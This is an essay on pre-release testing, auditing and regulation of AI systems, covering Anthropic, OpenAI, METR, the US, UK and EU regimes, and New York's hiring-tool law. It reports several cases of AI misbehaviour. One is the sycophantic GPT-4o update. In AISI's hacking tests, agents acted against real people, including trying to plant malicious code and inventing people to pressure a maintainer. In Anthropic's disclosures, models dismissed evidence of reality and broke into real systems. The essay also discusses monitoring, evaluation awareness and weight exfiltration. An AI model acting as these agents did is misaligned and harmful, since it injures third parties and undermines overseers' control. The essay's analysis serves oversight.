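How strict the rule should be depends on what is at stake. As an illustration, suppose that releasing a system brings society a benefit of 20 if the system is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 10%. Releasing it untested is worth, on average, 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Now suppose that a test costs 2, catches half of all harmful systems and gives no false alarms. The developer drops any system that fails. Out of 100 systems, 90 are harmless and pass, five are harmful and pass, and five are harmful and fail. The average value rises to 0.9 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 11, so society should want the test even though it misses half of the harmful systems. If the test also wrongly failed a tenth of the harmless systems, the value would fall to 9.2, which is still better than no test.

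Of the 95 systems that pass, five are harmful, so a system that passes has a 5.3% chance of being harmful. A developer that required this chance to be at most 1% would release none of them. That would be a mistake here, because release has a positive expected value whenever the chance of harm is below one in six, and releasing a system that has passed is worth 13.7 on average.

If the loss from releasing a harmful system is 1,000 instead of 100, release is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 2%. The 5.3% chance that remains after a pass is then too high, and the test would have to catch at least 82% of harmful systems for a pass to justify release. A permissive rule may therefore suit an algebra tutor that a school can switch off, but a model that could help somebody start an epidemic needs a strict one.

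Safeguards can add more value than testing. Suppose filters reduce the benefit of a harmless system from 20 to 17 and the harm from a harmful one from 100 to 20. Releasing the system with filters but without the test then has an expected value of 13.3, compared with 11 for using the test without filters. Using both lowers the value to 12.3, because with filters in place the test prevents too little harm to justify using it.

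That calculation assumes that the filters work. According to a post on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, had a gap that the company had failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A developer that relies on safeguards because it cannot determine what its model can do should probably put some of the resources it saves into testing those safeguards.

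### Why the firm skips the test

The firm that decides whether to release a system bears only part of the loss that a harmful release causes society. Suppose it receives the whole benefit of 20 but bears a tenth of the loss, so it loses 10 if the release is harmful. Without the test, it expects 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17. With the test, it expects 0.9 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 − 2 = 15.5. Even with correct calculations, the firm skips a test that society would want.

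This firm profits from release as long as the chance of harm is below two in three. It would therefore release a system that was more likely than not to be harmful, which is a worse failure than skipping the test.

| Who decides | Release untested | Test, and release if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 8 | 11 |
| Firm that bears a tenth of the loss | 17 | 15.5 |
| Firm that bears half of the loss | 13 | 13.5 |
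| Firm that bears all of the loss, but loses a quarter of the benefit to a rival while it tests | 8 | 6.5 |

Liability works by raising the firm's share of the loss. The test costs 2 and saves the firm 5 times that share, so the firm will run it once it expects to bear more than 40% of the loss. Courts may struggle to impose that share when victims cannot trace the harm or when several companies share the blame. They also cannot make a firm with assets worth 30 pay 40, and after the largest harms the firm may have nothing left to pay with.

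A modest penalty could be enough to enforce a legal duty to test, since the firm gains only 1.5 by skipping the test. But the firm would then look for the cheapest test that satisfies the law. A useless test that costs 0.2 leaves it with 16.8, compared with 15.5 from a good one. The duty therefore has to cover the quality of the test, and someone outside the firm needs to be able to judge that quality.

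Competition can give a firm reason to skip testing even when it is liable for all the harm it causes. In the last row of the table, the firm bears the whole loss from any harm but still does better by not testing, because testing takes long enough for a rival to win a quarter of its benefit. Society loses much less from the delay than the firm does, since the rival's customers also benefit, at least if the rival's product is as safe. A rule that delays all competitors equally would remove this reason to skip the test, but only among the companies it covers.

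Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the worked example, a reputation for testing would have to be worth more than 1.5 to the firm in recruits or sales.

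This is plausible, though the evidence is one chief executive's experience. Reputation also works best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company tests its models but can't easily judge whether the tests are any good. Amodei proposes legislation in the same essay, including requirements for testing and auditing, so he evidently doesn't expect reputation to be enough.

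### How OpenAI decided on the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a real example of the permissive rule. By OpenAI's account, it had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on some expert testers' subjective impressions, despite good results in its tests and user trial. Under that framing, the people with doubts had to justify withholding the update.

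OpenAI's experts try each new model before launch in sessions it calls "vibe checks". In this case, nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. They could report that something was wrong but not what harm it would do.

The good results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial also measured thumbs ratings. To that extent, it tested whether the model had learned to please users, as the new signal had trained it to do, and provided no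 independent evidence that pleasing them was good for them.

Under the strict rule, somebody would have asked which test had ruled out sycophancy, a known concern at the company, and found that none had. Delaying the release to build one would probably have done little harm, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o and this was one of a series of updates to its personality and helpfulness. However, OpenAI's experts have presumably also had vague doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped for every such doubt might release very little. OpenAI's account does not show how often such doubts are right.

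OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the rollout finished. Even a mistake that brief can reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

Besides the sycophancy test and the promise to block launches over bad behaviour, the company announced some smaller changes:

- It will sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users who opt in try a model and comment on it before launch. Volunteers may notice what experts miss, although they are unlikely to resemble the users who most need protection.
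- It will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be minor.
- It will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, having concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This should help with flattery that people tire of. It may not help with flattery that they go on enjoying.

OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals moves it partway from the permissive rule towards the strict one. The company still decides when an impression is strong enough to block a launch.

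### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the more detailed assessments of 2026, developers write out their whole argument for outsiders to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). It concludes that this risk was low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

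Anthropic bases its conclusion on several claims that partly back one another up. It argues that its models are unlikely to have a strong ability to act undetected, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model is misaligned in a known way, or only in certain contexts, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The company claims only that these safeguards are "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unnoticed. It also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

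In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

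A decision-maker could use this review to justify either releasing the system or holding it back. The permissive rule would allow release, because two parties have looked for a serious risk and both think it is low. The strict rule would not, because the outside party found that the evidence does not rule out the danger.

Assessors' reasons for judging the risk to be low matter more for the next model than for this one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one assessor sees a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that a capable model would try and get past the safeguards. Another assessor puts the first chance at 10% and the second at 1%. Both put the total risk at 0.1%. If the developer then builds a model that is certainly capable, the risk rises to 10% on the first assessor's view and to 1% on the second's. METR's reasoning is closer to the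 first assessor's. If it is right, the developer cannot carry a finding of low risk over to a more capable model.

METR's reviewers had limited means of checking the claims in Anthropic's report. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after receiving its comments. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

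Giving an assessor more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

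In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A precursor is of little use as an early warning if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. In an earlier review, dated May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

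### Risks that begin before release

A check just before public release suits products that mainly endanger their users. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, and an unsold car in a warehouse hurts nobody. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why a powerful AI model is different:

- Somebody may steal the weights. A developer can end public access or internal use, but once it has trained a model, the risk of theft remains for as long as it keeps the weights.
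- Employees may misuse a model that the public does not know exists.
- An AI agent working inside the company may pursue aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. This could happen even during training.

Tests at release, however good, come too late for dangers that arise during development and internal use. METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens, for which governments require laboratory security long before any product exists. It still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent harm by outside users. It also recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure the weights of existing models before building stronger ones, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Developers should also, in its view, publish how they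 make these decisions and protect whistleblowers.

Internal use is now extensive. Mowshowitz lists criticisms of Anthropic from the campaigner Nathan Calvin, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks and that the compliance framework Anthropic adopted has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that Claude's role in development was ordinary business and that the framework was necessary for flexibility. Anthropic describes a review before internal deployment, so the dispute is about whether anything obliges the company to act on that review.

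Some assessments are no longer tied to a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month. One advantage of assessing whatever a company is running in a given period is that the assessment includes unreleased models.

Developers can also act on test results during development. In August 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of its forthcoming model Astra after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. If it had tested only the finished model, it would have learned of this progress too late to pause development.

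### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models to improve future ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a more capable successor, perhaps faster than people can check the results. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

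This puts a pause at one of the points METR had identified, between the end of training and an important internal use. A flaw in the new model then has less chance to spread into the next one before anybody has looked for it. But two weeks is a short time to find behaviour that is rare or that the model shows only when it doesn't detect a test. The value of the wait also depends on what the company does when it ends. If the tests are inconclusive, the company again has to choose between the permissive rule and the strict one.

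The wait also does not protect the weights, which a thief can steal on the first day. Another Anthropic measure, postponing the pretraining of its next model, is better suited to that problem because a model that does not exist yet cannot be stolen. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, explains that the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause addresses the more familiar danger from outside users.

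Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Responding for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

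Both assessments may be correct. Amodei is describing how the delay sets Anthropic back, and the forecasters are estimating how it affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. During the delay, rivals keep working and Anthropic's researchers continue with smaller experiments. Anthropic is in the same position as a firm that tests its product while a competitor sells, except that it chose to accept the loss.

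A voluntary wait, unlike a government review period, lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The critics' list that Mowshowitz reproduces includes Anthropic's decision to abandon its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei has said that he could extend the training delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That is close to the strict rule, but Anthropic itself will judge whether it is satisfied.

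## Who tests and audits before release, and with what powers

Anthropic does not need approval from any public body to resume pretraining. Several public bodies test AI systems, however, and some laws require companies to assess the systems they use.

In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are so good at hacking that they need special handling. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, assesses models more broadly. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools, and the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act concern the people a system affects.

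| Body or law | What it examines | Access and time | Can it stop a release? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Advanced hacking capability | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Not under the order | Neither the tests nor the framework |
| CAISSI | Capabilities and safety of advanced models | Voluntary | No | Draft guidance, but no more reports on models |
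| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, some effects on society | Voluntary, with no fixed period | No | Its research and an incident report |
| European Commission | Developers' compliance and risks to society at large | Can demand documents and access, with no fixed period | Can restrict or recall a model, but does not approve it beforehand | No duty to publish evaluations |
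| Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity | An auditor hired by the employer, every year | Bars tools without a recent audit, whatever the result | A summary on the employer's website |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Expected harm to people's rights | The deployer writes it before first use | Not by itself | A summary, for public authorities only |

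Only the European Commission has an explicit power to take an advanced model off the market, and even in the EU a developer can release one without asking permission. The American and British testers see a model before release only if its developer agrees. New York employers need an audit of the tool they use, but a bad result does not prevent them from using it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using them. The process has four steps:

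1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using the classified benchmarks and a threshold, after consulting other security and technology officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", chosen together with the government, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

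The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. The agencies completed the framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

There is a good case for this design. If the government published its hacking benchmarks, developers could train for them and attackers could learn from them. Early access gives defenders a head start. Another part of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. The 30-day limit limits the harm from delay. Because the framework is voluntary,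 the administration could set it up in two months without waiting for Congress.

The drawback is that the test is narrow. A model could go through the whole process without anyone checking whether it helps novices with pathogens or flatters people in distress.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the policy research group the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch an error, which Liu argues weakens the process's credibility. The order also gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors.

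The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration, and consultation is a weak check on a technical mistake. Poor elicitation once made GPT-4 Turbo look far worse at hacking than it was. If the NSA's testers made the same mistake, they could put a dangerous model below the threshold, and it would reach the public without defenders getting their head start.

The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers, who know their models well and could correct some errors. A company will probably complain if the government overestimates its model and asks for a month's access, but it has little reason to point out an underestimate.

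Secrecy makes all this harder to judge. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential. The administration has not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Protecting the test questions is a good reason for secrecy, but a much weaker one for withholding procedural details such as how long a review takes and what happens when its result is inconclusive.

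### How voluntary the American tests are

A developer can refuse the tests without breaking the order, but the government has other ways to stop a model. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that within eleven days of Trump signing the order, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because the government, citing national security, had imposed export controls on them. The controls are consistent with the order, which leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. But a company that has seen two models go offline may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

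Journalists covering the subject already describe the arrangement as something like licensing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before each release of an advanced model, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Two other proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none of the three is law.

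An informal veto might stop a dangerous release that a purely voluntary system would let through. But only officials can see the standard, so developers cannot plan for it, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because of a test result or for some other reason. If officials allow a release, the public doesn't learn whether the model passed a test or was tested at all.

The administration has also begun to push for private audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This should add some outside scrutiny, but the auditors would still depend on the developers that hire them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies'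 own tests or on assessors the companies select. That overstates the problem, since governments also run tests, but the new audits would not resolve it.

### The federal testing centre

CAISSI, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would be the obvious body to publish independent results, but the order does not mention it. Its new name uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose director the order lists among the many officials to consult.

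In June, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress began asking about the halt in August. In November, an Associated Press investigation found that the reports had still not resumed (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

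The centre is also moving closer to the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre.

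Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Warnings have often gone unheeded, and a tester who reports to the White House has a better chance of getting somebody to act on them. But unless the reports are published, outsiders cannot see whether officials acted on a warning or buried it.

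Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing much faster than the capacity to check them, and that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. To keep developers from training for the test, an assessor could publish the method and results but keep the current questions private, as examination boards do.

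The centre is still working. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about how to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, but might not oblige anyone to publish the staff's findings.

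### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute has the staff that CAISSI lacks. Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech that it has over a hundred technical experts (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). It receives models under voluntary agreements with the major developers (Country News, *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). These agreements can give it better access than any customer has. For some tests, developers let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

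Developers that share models voluntarily can also withhold them. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. According to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Kelly adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

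A government can reasonably want to see a powerful new model from its own companies before a foreign government does, even an allied one. But if the American review lasts until launch day, the British institute can test the model only after release, too late to influence the launch. The order of testing would matter little if the American review finished early. The loss is larger because the American results are secret, so a British assessment might have been the only independent one the public could read.

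On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. If that includes the September models, at least part of the testing took place after their public release. Legislation could give the institute a right of access, but the government has so far promised only to explore stronger protections, including ways to identify and report near misses. The minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but ignoring this advice would not break the law.

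### When the test itself is dangerous

Besides facing the American request, the institute had paused its own highest-risk hacking tests that month because some of the agents in them had acted against real people.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually open account of tests the institute ran in July. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents try to solve a hacking challenge, and it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To find out how much the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused.

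The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The shares of runs affected, about a fifth for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and usable accounts behind, and later agents found and used them, so several of the nine runs belong to one episode. The conditions were also unlike those that customers get.

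AISI gives several causes. The agents kept trying to finish a hard task. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where one was available. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough as newer models became more capable.

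By the report's own account, this was a governance failure at an organisation whose job is to prevent such failures. An old risk assessment had become a standing permission. The institute's response was much better. It paused the tests, informed the people affected, published what had happened and announced plans for an outside review by METR. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests and reassessed how it designs them. The institute was then able to resume most of its testing.

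Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Taylor notes that systems from OpenAI and Meta also hacked third parties during tests last summer.

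In Anthropic's cases, a model's belief that it was being tested may have made it behave worse, since breaking into a simulated company harms nobody. Researchers usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. The British evidence is less clear because the institute does not know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If a model treats anything that looks like a test as harmless, testers cannot rely on its judgement to contain it, and a real company that resembles a test could also be in danger.

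The incidents also show a trade-off between a test's validity and its safety. An agent without internet access may fail at something a real attacker's agent could do, which makes the test less informative. But giving the agent access puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. Close monitoring and a short list of permitted websites recover some of the realism, but probably not all.

### The European Commission's powers

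In the EU, a regulator may now be able to punish a developer for such a test. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

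These powers are much stronger than those of any American or British tester, but the Commission doesn't use them to approve models before release. A developer whose model may pose systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess the risk, but can then release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so the burden of proof is on the regulator, as it is under a permissive rule.

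By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

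The lawyers' argument rests on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption is sensible, since a university laboratory should not need to comply with product law to try out an idea. But the same provision excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment.

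Each side can find support in that definition. Anthropic meant its tests to take place in a simulation, and nobody intends Claude to be used for breaking into a stranger's network. But the tests did reach the outside world, and it would be odd if a developer's configuration error exempted its conduct from the law. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on sale when it is tested. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to carry out adversarial tests, which suggests that its drafters saw testing as at least partly the regulator's concern.

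The outcome matters beyond these two companies. If the exemption covers the incidents, European law protects people from a model only once it is on the market, though the most permissive tests often happen before then. If it doesn't, developers may respond by making their tests safer or less realistic, and less realistic tests would reveal less about what the models can do.

### New York City's Local Law 144

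New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias no more than a year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten working days before using it.

The audit's main number is the impact ratio. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the selection rate of a group is the share of its members whom the tool selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

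impact ratio of group *g* = selection rate of *g* ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability.

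American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example can publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The ratio can also overstate or understate a disparity. With so few applicants, the gap of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance could explain most of it. The city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling makes the ratio more stable but can hide one employer whose ratio is far worse than the others'.

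An impact ratio also does not measure a tool's effect in the strict sense, because it does not compare the tool's results with what would have happened without it. The audit's ratio of 0.75 would be an improvement for women if the company's managers used to interview 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.5. It would be a decline if they used to interview 40% of the men and 38% of the women, a ratio of 0.95.

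For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that treats the tool's score as one of several factors, and not the most heavily weighted, can decide that it has nothing to publish. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that is breaking the law or one that uses no tool, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

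Employers have some reason to take the narrow view, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio on the company's website as evidence in court. The penalty for not publishing is up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use could cost more than half a million dollars. But the penalty deters employers only if someone is likely to notice that they haven't published.

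In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department waits mainly for complaints, and it had received two. Candidates rarely know that a hiring tool rejected them, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers break the law. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

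The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might be lawful, because the rules define a covered tool narrowly. Even so, both bodies had access to the same websites, and the gap between their results suggests that the department's staff were not equipped to do the checking.

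### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The EU's AI Act requires a much broader assessment than New York does, but less measurement. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must assess how they could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

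The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. For example, a benefits office planning to use AI to select claims for investigation might write that the system could wrongly flag people with irregular incomes, that a caseworker will review each flag, and that claimants can appeal.

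These are good questions, and answering them might lead the office to notice something its supplier never considered. But the office could answer them all without running a test. It does not have to estimate how many people with irregular incomes the system would wrongly flag, or check a year later how many it did. The office sends the result to the national regulator, mostly through a standard questionnaire. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the office starts using the system.

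Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the duty has not begun. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, and this one now starts on 2 December 2027. Until then, a benefits office can use a high-risk system without writing down whom it might harm, although the Commission can already inspect the most advanced models.

### Who measures capability and who asks about effects

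These cases broadly support the claim that the bodies able to measure AI systems assess capability, while the laws that address effects on people rely on paperwork. The American framework fits this pattern exactly, as does the fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers effects on people without requiring any numbers.

The other cases fit less well. The British institute, AISI, says it tests for impacts on society as well as for dangerous capabilities. Its July incident was about behaviour, because what mattered was the agents' choices. CAISSI's latest draft is about uplift, which takes a human trial to measure properly. Such a trial comes closer to measuring an effect than any benchmark does, though it covers only a few volunteers over a short period.

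New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception because it requires a measurement. But the employer chooses the auditor and decides whether the law applies, and the city has done little to check either that decision or the audit's results. New York mainly lacks people who can do the measuring, while the British institute has those people but no legal power to demand access to a model.

Narayan compared Britain's plans for AI to its early regulation of factories, but the comparison fits New York even better. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833, Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

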